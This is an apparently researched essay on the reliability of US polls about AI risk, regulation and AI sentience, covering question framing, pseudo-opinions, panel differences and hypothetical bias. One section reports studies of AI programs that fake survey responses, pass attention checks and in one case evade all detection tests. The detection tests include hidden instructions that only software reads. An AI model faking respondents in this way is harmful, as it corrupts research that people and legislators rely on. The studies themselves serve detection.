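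In Pew's surveys, concern about AI in daily life jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as chatbots were becoming popular, and has stayed within a couple of points of 51% since. Fear of extinction can therefore rise and fall while general unease stays the same. Pew's latest survey is from June 2026, before the worst of that year's incidents. A Quinnipiac poll that September, after those incidents, found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March.

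The gap between Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 53% is more likely due to the answer options than to a rise in pessimism during 2026. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. The questions also differed in scope, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and Gallup asked about society.

In YouGov's polls, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The subgroups are small, but even with only 250 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about 9 points, or 11 after a typical allowance for weighting, well below the 19-point rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a divide on a differently worded question, with 53% of Democrats and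 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

The rise in concern among liberals also helps explain the gap between YouGov's 45% in the spring and Quinnipiac's 73% in September. If conservatives are a third of adults and everyone else's concern rose as much as liberals' did, national concern on YouGov's question would have risen by about 12 points since April 2023, from 46% to 58%. That estimate is generous, because moderates' concern probably rose less than liberals'. It still leaves a 15-point gap, which must come from differences between the two questions and the two pollsters' methods.

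Pollsters can measure change more precisely by interviewing the same people again. This removes most of the error that comes from drawing different people for each survey. It can also show whether people changed their minds in opposite directions while the total stayed steady. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in its February and March survey.

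### Support compared with what?

The stop and slow-down figures suggest that support for a policy depends on which alternatives are offered. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, tested this directly in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters, recruited from opt-in panels, to choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
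| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |
| Ban on local data centers, or data centers with no AI rules | Ban 57%, no rules 21% |
| Ban on local data centers, or data centers with AI rules | Ban 38%, with rules 47% |

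The wording of each ban stayed the same, but the alternative to it changed. Support for banning more powerful AI fell by 42 points when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation. If all the respondents answered both questions, at least 42% of them chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards, so they were using the ban to reject an unregulated industry.

An ordinary question that asks whether people support or oppose a ban leaves them to guess what would happen without one. A voter might prefer standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. She will support the ban if she expects no regulation without it, and oppose it if she expects standards instead. Two voters with the same preferences can give opposite answers, so the percentage partly measures guesses about what the government would otherwise do. This could also affect the surveys on banning sentient AI, none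 of which said what would happen without a ban.

The figure a legislator should use depends on what will happen if the ban fails. The 63% is relevant if there is no other bill, and the 21% if a bill on standards is waiting for a vote. The three results are at least consistent, since standards beat a ban, a ban beats no regulation, and standards beat no regulation by the widest margin. Respondents choosing at random would be unlikely to produce such an orderly ranking.

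The descriptions of the policies probably widened the margins. In the full questionnaire, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), "no regulation" meant holding users responsible for all illegal activity and the companies for none. The standards option included guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, and mentioned no downside. The institute says most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but no objections appear in these three. The ban was also milder than the word suggests, because more powerful systems "would be made illegal for the time being", until research had proved them safe.

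Support for banning local data centers fell less, by 19 points to 38%, when people could choose data centers with rules instead. Those rules covered AI safety, security, transparency and help for workers who lose their jobs, but not electricity bills, water or noise, so many of those who still wanted a ban may have had ordinary local objections. Democrats split evenly at 44%, while Republicans preferred data centers with rules by 54% to 29%.

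The institute also asked voters to choose between data centers with rules and data centers without them, and 73% chose rules, including 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. The institute concluded that majorities of both parties accept a local data center if it comes with guardrails. But both options allowed the data center, and when people could refuse it, 47% accepted.

Support for some kind of government oversight was much firmer. Across eight framings, it ranged from 59% for national-security testing of advanced models to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. This range reflects differences in policy as well as wording, so the lowest figure matters more. The question on national-security testing included critics' arguments that it would give the government too much influence and slow down American AI, yet 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it. The Program for Public Consultation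 (2025), at the University of Maryland, similarly found that majorities were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

Statements presented without an alternative or a counterargument drew more agreement than any of the eight framings. The institute found that 86% of people agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". It also found that 84% agreed with a statement that combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who doubts the risk but sees no harm in Congress looking into it has no good way to answer the second statement. Both figures are less useful than the 59%, because the questions gave people hardly any reason to disagree.

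### Do messages and descriptions change answers?

People may support oversight without worrying about catastrophe. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, found that respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Elsey and Moss (2023) likewise found no robust link between expecting extinction and wanting AI regulated, though people who expected extinction within 50 years were more likely to support a pause. High support for rules is therefore weak evidence of fear, and people whom a campaign failed to frighten might still support them.

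Engagious also tried to persuade people to worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. The argument was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. YouGov's figures also showed only liberals becoming more concerned, although many other things could have caused that. What people think of the messengers' motives may matter too. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human deaths believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

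Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared themes instead of messengers. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, so a typical person saw each message three or four times. Respondents picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message that people pick as most compelling and least compelling equally often scores zero.

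Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk came last. The ranking was fairly consistent across the population, although existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. A single badly received message can noticeably lower the average of a theme with only three messages. This happened to mental health, whose average rose to about zero when one message was excluded. In that message, the speaker said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

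This method can only rank messages against each other, and the experiment had no control group that read nothing. Some theme would come last even if every message were persuasive, so the experiment can't show that messages about extinction fail to change opinions, or that messages about jobs succeed. Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for themes that would mobilise the public, and their results are more useful to campaigners than to legislators trying to interpret a poll.

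Pollsters have to describe AI somehow, and critics often object to words that make it sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words affect people's views of AI. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The articles described the systems in either human-like or plain terms. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The effect of the language is the average change in answers among readers of the human-like version minus the average change among readers of the plain version.

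After excluding people who failed a comprehension test, Hou and colleagues had 718 participants in these four groups. They measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans will lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means that the results are five times as probable if the language makes no difference as if it does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

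With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. The result was less clear for language models alone, where seven outcomes favoured no effect, one weakly favoured an effect and five were inconclusive. Human-like wording probably doesn't distort polls much, but the inconclusive outcomes for language models included loss of control, which matters most for surveys about catastrophe. These findings also make Monmouth's phrase about computers thinking for themselves a less convincing explanation for its gloomy results, though reading an article may affect people differently from answering a question that contains the phrase.

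A further 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). These figures measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. Their ratings of how responsible users and developers are for harm changed little, as did their overall expectations about AI replacing human work. The evidence was again inconclusive on whether their answers changed about humans losing control of AI.

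Hou and colleagues had no comparison group and only compared these 97 people's answers with their earlier ones, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the experiment was about. The participants also answered right after reading, so the change may not have lasted.

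## Who answers, and do they mean it?

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, reading a few pages of alarming articles changed some people's answers, which suggests that their views weren't very firm. Political scientists call an answer a non-attitude if the respondent had no opinion before being asked and made one up on the spot. Surveys about AI probably collect many of these, because few people have had a reason to decide whether a machine's suffering would matter.

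### Opinions made up on the spot

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues many people switched sides between interviews, although the overall split barely moved. On the government's role in housing and electric power, answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had really been changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority had stable opinions and that the rest were answering more or less at random.

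Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to vague questions instead. Someone with a steady opinion may read a vague question differently each time and so give different answers. Rewriting the question could help in that case, but not if people have no opinion to report.

Asking about an invented law is a cleaner test, because nobody can have a prior opinion about it. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. A substantial minority took a side, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The Washington Post repeated the experiment in 1995, telling some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did. Democrats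 and Republicans tended to follow their own party's supposed position.

The Post's result fits John Zaller's theory, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), that most people hold partly conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind first. Someone asked about AI rights might think of a film about a mistreated robot and support them, or think of a chatbot's mistake and oppose them. Either response would be sincere, but a different question earlier in the survey could have reversed it.

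Converse's and Zaller's accounts predict different errors. Suppose 60% of a sample have a view on banning sentient AI and favour a ban by four to one, while the other 40% answer at random, as Converse's account suggests. The poll will report 68% support (48% + 20%), which overstates the share of the sample who want a ban (48%) and understates support among people with a view (80%). Random answers always pull the result towards an even split. If Zaller is right, the uncommitted 40% move together in whatever direction the news or the question wording pushes them, and the error can be much larger.

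Elsey and Moss called the results of their 2023 poll on AI risk preliminary because the topic was probably new to most respondents, and said more work was needed to distinguish meaningful attitudes from "pseudo-opinions". The obvious next step would be to interview the same people twice about AI, as was done for other issues in the data Converse used.

### Answering with little effort

Even people who have opinions may not think carefully enough to report them accurately. Jon Krosnick argued in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991) that respondents often settle for an answer that is good enough. They pick the first acceptable option, give every item in a list the same rating, or say "don't know" to avoid thinking. Krosnick expected this to happen more when the question is hard, when respondents find that kind of thinking difficult,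 and when they don't care about the result. At least the first condition applies to surveys that ask what people owe to conscious software.

Acquiescence is one of these shortcuts, since agreeing with a statement takes less effort than looking for reasons to reject it. It may have affected the 2025 wave of Pulse, a repeated Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 US adults. About half of them rated their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3. The average was 1.2 for a statement that AI poses severe dangers and 1.0 for one that put issues such as bias and privacy ahead of more speculative harms. The second statement plays down the dangers in the first, yet people who agreed more with one also tended to agree more with the other.

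Acquiescence can't be the whole explanation. A statement in favour of speeding up AI development averaged −0.3, and people who liked it tended to reject the warnings, so respondents weren't agreeing with everything. Rethink Priorities suggests that people who worry about one AI risk simply worry about others too. In support of this, a version of the ethics statement that did not mention speculative harms averaged 1.4 among the people who saw it. Many respondents seem to have been endorsing the general idea that AI needs watching, without paying much attention to which risks should come first. A policymaker who wanted to know how to divide a budget between bias and catastrophe would learn little from their answers. (Some question formats reduce acquiescence, and a later section covers them.)

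### Cheering for a side

In expressive responding, other respondents have an opinion but report a different one to support their side, since a false answer has no consequences for them. A Democrat might tell a pollster that unemployment rose under a Republican president while suspecting that it fell.

Two teams tested whether people mean their partisan answers by paying them to be accurate. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered small sums for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree. The gap between the parties shrank sharply. It shrank further when the researchers also paid people for admitting they didn't know, so part of the original gap came from people who didn't know and guessed in their party's favour. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, found that payments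 reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy, and so did simply asking people to answer accurately.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that people believe the answers they give when paid. Someone who distrusts official statistics might give the official figure to collect the money. But the experiments do show that the difference between two groups' answers can be much larger than the difference between their beliefs.

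This matters for AI because the gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's extinction polls has opened only since 2023. Liberals may have become more afraid, or they may have begun using the question to condemn technology companies. Researchers can't pay people for correctly predicting extinction, but they could pay for correct answers about recent events, such as whether AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, or for correct forecasts that can be checked within a year. If the gap disappeared on those questions, there would be more reason to doubt that the gap on extinction reflects a real difference in belief.

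Paying for correct answers is even less useful for moral questions, because the researcher would have to know whether a sentient machine deserves protection, for example. Paying people to agree with the majority or with a panel of philosophers would reward them for guessing what those groups think. People can state moral views they don't hold, but researchers can find this out only by seeing what they will give up for those views.

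An easier way to check honesty is to ask people what others think. A person who is embarrassed to admit fearing extinction can still say that many others fear it. Elsey and Moss asked respondents what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that a few people were hiding their fears, but it could equally mean that people overestimate how worried others are, as Elsey and Moss acknowledge. The results give little sign that many people exaggerated their own fear, since their guesses about others should then have been lower.

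### How much people think about AI

People's answers are more likely to change with the wording of a question when they rarely think about the subject. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss estimated that 72% of US adults worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. In the Pulse survey of February to April 2025, 56% worried only a little (37%) or not at all (19%), and 29% worried a fair amount. Rethink Priorities estimates that a randomly chosen adult in 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one in April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. Most of the increase came before the autumn of 2024.

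These questions still prompt people to think about AI. Gallup (2026) avoids this by phoning a random sample each month and asking "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", which got 1% in September and no more than that in any earlier month of 2026. Gallup may have counted some people who fear for their jobs because of AI under unemployment, but that category also got only 1% in September.

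In the same month, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival. Both results can be true because Quinnipiac's question measures how people react to a danger once someone mentions it, while Gallup's measures whether it comes to mind ahead of all the country's other problems. Gallup's question is a very severe test. The environment, pollution and climate change together also got 1% in September, and few people would infer that Americans don't care about them. The 1% is good evidence that hardly any voters put AI first, but almost no evidence of how many would support a law on it.

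AI comes up more often in answers to a narrower open question. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. AI appeared on 7% of lists in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Each survey had about 300 participants, so the last rise, of 9 points, exceeds its margin of error of about 6 points. The organisation itself warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 24% isn't very meaningful by itself. The upward trend is more convincing, since nothing in the question suggests AI.

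### Reasons in people's own words

Asking people to explain an answer shows whether they understood the question as the pollster did. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed with a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample for their reasons and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed.

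The most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Many objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone who thinks this might still support action on AI, but pollsters would count them as a sceptic. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. One person in the last group pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation. That was fair in 2023, but an opinion based on current products could change as soon as the products do. Around 9% thought people would stay in control, often because they believed a program can only do what someone programmed it to do.

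The researchers did not formally sort the comments of those who agreed, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. These people may have agreed without thinking much about it, or they may have been too busy to write more, so their comments don't show that support was less considered than opposition. The reasons people give when asked also may not be the ones that led to their answer.

### Two suppliers, two publics

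Pollsters who ask identical questions can get different results if they recruit respondents through different companies. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 US adults recruited by Ipsos and 1,510 recruited through Prolific.

| Answer | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Some current AI is sentient | 17% | 11% |
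| No current AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have read a book about AI ethics or moral status | 15% | 32% |

Answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In samples this large, a difference of about 4 points is statistically significant, so many of these differences could still be small. The 9-point gap on the ban is well above that threshold.

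Measured differences between the people in the two samples explain little of the gaps in their answers. The Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI than the Ipsos sample, even though Pauketat and colleagues had chosen Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. They estimated how much of each gap came from the measured differences, including age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. These differences accounted for 4% of the gap in moral concern about AI and 8% of the gap on an index of caution about sentient AI. Giving the two samples the same make-up would have widened the gaps in belief in AI minds and in perceived threat by about 40%.

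These results suggest that weighting a Prolific sample by the usual characteristics would not make it match the Ipsos sample, because the two groups differ in some way that nobody measured.

One possible reason the Ipsos sample scored higher than the Prolific sample is that its members may have been more inclined to agree or to choose high ratings. That would fit the results Pauketat and colleagues compared, because the Ipsos sample scored higher on all six indices, which cover both sympathy for AI and fear of it. But Prolific users were more likely to say they had read a book on AI ethics or moral status, which counts against this explanation. A third of them said so, as did 15% of the Ipsos sample, and both figures are hard to believe.

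Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos figures as more representative, and the Ipsos sample did match the census on more characteristics. But Ipsos drew it from several commercial panels, which people also sign up for. A comparison with a random sample would be needed to show which supplier was more accurate. Until then, readers should treat 9 points as a realistic estimate of how much the choice of supplier alone can change a figure about AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's 24% also comes from Prolific, and awareness of extinction risk may well be lower among people who have less to do with AI.

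### People who answer falsely

Some respondents in opt-in panels lie or click at random to earn the fee. Pew Research Center asked people in one such panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no Americans are, but a noticeable share of the younger respondents said "yes". Pew has found that bogus respondents tend to give positive answers whatever the question, perhaps because a "yes" often qualifies people for more paid surveys.

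This distorts rare opinions far more than common ones. If a share *b* of the sample is bogus and says "yes" at rate *y*, while real respondents say "yes" at rate *p*, the poll reports:

(1 − *b*) × *p* + *b* × *y*

Suppose 5% of respondents are bogus and 80% of those say "yes". An opinion held by 60% of real people would then poll at 61%, but one held by 2% would poll at 5.9%, almost three times too high. Under the same assumptions, if a survey reported that 17% of people think some current AI is sentient, the true figure would be about 14%. This error should therefore have little effect on findings of majority support for regulation, but it can greatly inflate estimates of how many people hold rare and startling beliefs about AI.

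Much of the fraud is organised. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a global industry of people who answer surveys for money and Facebook posts selling worker accounts. Respondents who look like bots often turn out to be people in other countries who speak little English.

### Answers written by AI

Pollsters have long caught careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" on a particular line. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks and gave answers that suited its assigned age, income and education. The experiment showed that AI could fake survey responses convincingly, but it did not measure how often anyone was doing so.

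Estimates of how many survey participants use AI to answer depend on what counts as using it. By the broadest measure, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That is an upper limit, since people also copy text for other reasons. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) examined the keystrokes, pasted text and answers of 250 people who took a survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use in at least one written answer from fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They couldn't tell whether the AI had invented an answer or only corrected its grammar. They found no sign of AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they had asked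 not to use it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse.

Software that completes an entire survey by itself is a more serious problem, because it also answers the multiple-choice questions that produce the headline results. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 ways to detect it. They first gave the survey to 211 people in person to find out which tests real humans fail. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, so a researcher who relied on those tests would mistake many people for AI. Both people and AI passed some of the other tests.

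Five tests worked well. One checked for unnatural typing, such as very even timing or too few keystrokes. Another was a question that AI can answer but hardly any human can. Two used instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see. The fifth was an automated check for bots. Zhang and colleagues then counted the respondents on seven platforms who failed at least one test.

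| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The samples ranged from 76 to 205 people, so the order of the middle rows in the table could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is far too large for that. If every AI respondent fails and 2.4% of humans do, about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the Mechanical Turk sample were AI. Those estimates are probably a little high, because people at home can fail by looking up answers or pasting text, which nobody did in front of a research assistant.

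These figures could also be too low if better software escaped detection. Zhang and colleagues invited experts to try to beat the tests, and the one expert who knew all of them in advance succeeded. That expert's program cost $6.23 per survey, while respondents earned $1, so nobody would run it for profit. A campaign or foreign government that wanted to change a poll's result might still use it. Replacing 100 people in a poll of 1,000 with programs that all say "yes" would turn an even split into 55% support, for about $620 at that price. Getting 100 accounts past the platform's identity checks would be harder.

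Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's work and its successors overstate the danger and mix up separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that concluded chatbots aren't doing so yet. Both research teams include people who work for Prolific or have advised it, which is a reason for caution. However, Zhang and colleagues, who list no Prolific staff among their authors, also found a low failure rate on Prolific.

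False answers are a particular problem for polls about AI because they are unlikely to cancel out. Software may well give unusual answers about AI, and so may people who use it to cheat. When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing the suspect answers cut the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average for people tested in person.

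The AI moral status surveys by Dreksler and colleagues and by AIMS in late 2024 were conducted before software that uses AI to answer surveys was widely available, so human fraud is the bigger concern for them. Online polls from 2026 may include AI responses as well. The AI Policy Institute recruited through Cint Exchange, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, and gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. This reduces the influence of careless people, but AI passes attention checks more reliably than humans do.

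### Who pays for the survey

Most of the detailed surveys on AI risk and AI moral status come from organisations with a stake in the answers. These organisations choose the questions and decide which results to put first, so they rarely need to falsify anything to support their position.

The AI company Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Its announcement begins with their hopes for AI, reporting that 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three. The AI Policy Institute, which presents its findings in a way that favours binding safety rules over voluntary ones, reports on an early page that 86% want an "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Both figures may be accurate, since a person can hope for a cancer cure and also want an off switch. But a legislator who saw only one of the announcements would get a lopsided picture, even with a sample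 as large as Anthropic's.

Sponsors can also choose how to combine the answers. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. Half would allow it until Congress passes a federal law, 20% would allow it indefinitely, and 16% would bar it entirely. The institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state laws could instead add the first and third groups and report that 66% want state regulation barred, either now or once Congress passes a law.

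Readers can make this kind of check only because the institute published every question and the full results. They can see from the exact wording whether a question left out an alternative or used a loaded description. The order of the questions shows what people had just been thinking about, and the percentages for "not sure" and "no opinion" show how many people a headline leaves out. Readers also need to know where the respondents came from, how the pollster weighted them and, increasingly, how it screened for AI and how many people it removed. The institute reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. That is reassuring about the institute's panel, but YouGov used the same wording, so any bias in the questions would have affected both surveys.

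A sponsor can publish one survey's questionnaire and still hide other surveys it ran. Preregistration, in which researchers file their plans before collecting data, makes hiding them harder. Pauketat and colleagues preregistered the 2024 AIMS wave and made the data public. In 2021 the AIMS researchers had also recorded their predictions, and the public attributed more of a mind to AI, and showed it more moral concern, than the researchers expected. That result suited the Sentience Institute's aims, but the institute also published the later fall in concern.

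## How far do stated payments exceed real ones?

Someone who tells a pollster that society should protect sentient AI pays nothing for saying so. Economists have spent decades measuring how much this affects people's answers. They ask one group whether they would pay for something, offer the same thing to a similar group for real money, and compare the results. The goods must be things a researcher can hand over, such as strawberries, hunting permits and electric juicers.

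### A vote at a card show

*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) describes one such experiment, held in April 2001 at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. The researchers invited visitors into a side room, paid them $10 each for coming, and showed them a small metal box with a crank. If the group "funded" the box, the experimenter would turn the crank and give everybody a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. set a world record for most consecutive games played. Only one of the more than 400 participants had ever seen such a stub.

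The group voted, and if more than half said yes, everyone in the room, including those who had voted no, had to pay $10 and got a stub. Otherwise nobody paid or got a stub. These rules made the souvenir stub work like a public good, because nobody could buy one alone or get one without paying.

Among the 96 people who voted for real, 46% said yes, compared with 60% of another 58 people who were told that their vote was hypothetical. Most of the real voters opposed the proposal, but a survey would have predicted that it would pass.

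Carson and colleagues also told some groups that if a majority voted yes, the roll of a ten-sided die would decide whether the vote counted.

| Chance that a "yes" majority would count | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 46% |
| 80% | 46 | 41% |
| 50% | 52 | 48% |
| 20% | 50 | 44% |
| 0% (purely hypothetical) | 58 | 60% |

People voted much the same way whether a "yes" majority meant they would certainly have to pay or only had a one-in-five chance of having to pay. Support was higher only when there was no chance of having to pay.

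The samples were so small that chance alone could explain the gap between the first and last rows, which has a margin of error of about 16 points. Combining all 244 voters who had something at stake, 45% of whom said yes, gives a gap of 15 points with a margin of 14, which is only just significant. The experiment was also too small to rule out a difference of around 15 points between a 20% chance of paying and certainty. Carson, Groves and List later published the theory and the experiment in a journal article, *Consequentiality* (2014).

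### How large is the gap?

Researchers usually report hypothetical bias as the ratio of the stated value to the real value, so a ratio of 1 means there is no gap. If one group says it would pay $27 on average and a similar group actually pays $20, the ratio is 1.35, and the stated value is 35% too high.

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated the typical ratio of stated to real payments. John List and Craig Gallet published an early one in 2001. Murphy, Allen and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005) applied stricter rules, including only studies that obtained the stated and real values by the same method. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (2019) pooled a larger set of studies, and Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* covered only things people buy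 in shops.

| Meta-analysis | Data | Stated value compared with real value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | About 3 times as high on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Mean 2.60 times, median 1.35 times |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | About twice as high |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt (consumer goods) | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | 21% higher on average |

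A few extreme results greatly raise the mean ratio of stated to real payments, which people who want to dismiss stated preferences tend to quote. In the data of Murphy and colleagues, half of the ratios were between 0.85 and 1.50. The ten largest averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54. A new study would therefore probably find a modest gap, with a small chance of finding an enormous one. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in the enormous gaps, so researchers can't tell beforehand whether their study will produce one.

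List and Gallet found a smaller gap for private goods, which people buy for themselves, than for public goods. Murphy and colleagues found the same result when they rechecked that data, but in their own data it appeared only when they included certain other variables in the model. The effect of the good is hard to separate from the effect of the method, partly because researchers tend to use auctions for private goods and referendums for public ones.

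Another of List and Gallet's findings did not hold up. They reported a larger gap between stated and real values when people say how much they would want to be paid to give something up than when they say how much they would pay to get it. That result came from eight observations. Two of them, both from one study, were at least 17 times the average of the rest, and that study used different methods to measure the stated and real values.

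The evidence on question formats is more consistent. Murphy and colleagues found smaller gaps when people chose between options, such as by voting yes or no at a given price, than when they named an amount or bid for the good. *Explaining Disparities between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values* (Little and Berrens, 2004) re-examined such design features with 29% more data than List and Gallet had. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on 131 studies and also found that choice experiments, in which people pick between packages with different features and prices, help reduce the gap.

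Larger stated values also tend to be less accurate. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, a stated value of $10 needs almost no correction, while one of $32.50 is twice the real value. This pattern is partly arithmetic. The stated value is the numerator in the ratio of stated to real value, so anything that inflates it also raises the ratio.

### When honesty is the best policy

The Tucson experiment tested a theory about why people might answer surveys truthfully. Carson and Groves set out the theory in full in 2007 and defended it in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011). They call a question consequential if respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about, and incentive compatible if a truthful answer always serves the respondent best.

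Suppose a government proposes an AI inspectorate that would cost every household $40 in tax, and surveys people about whether to go ahead. A woman who values the inspectorate at $60 would gain $20 from it, so her best answer is yes, which makes it slightly more likely to happen. A man who values it at $25 would lose $15, so his best answer is no. Neither can do better by lying, whatever other people say.

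The argument holds as long as they have some influence, however small. If one answer raises the chance of an inspectorate by one in a million, the woman's "yes" is worth a five-hundredth of a cent to her, and a "no" would lose her the same amount. The theory therefore predicts that people in Tucson would vote the same way whether their chance of paying was 20% or 100%.

The question must offer only two options, and more "yes" answers must make the policy more likely. If the policy goes ahead, everyone must pay, however they answered. The answers must not affect any other offer. If a respondent thought that rejecting a $40 version would lead to a $20 version, she might say no even though she would rather pay $40 than go without.

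The Tucson experiment also tested that last condition. Some groups heard that if the proposal passed, there was a 20% chance that everyone would pay for the stubs and an 80% chance that everyone would get them free. Support rose to 71%. A "yes" now cost $2 on average, so these people weren't being dishonest in any ordinary sense, but reading the 71% as support for paying $10 would have been badly wrong.

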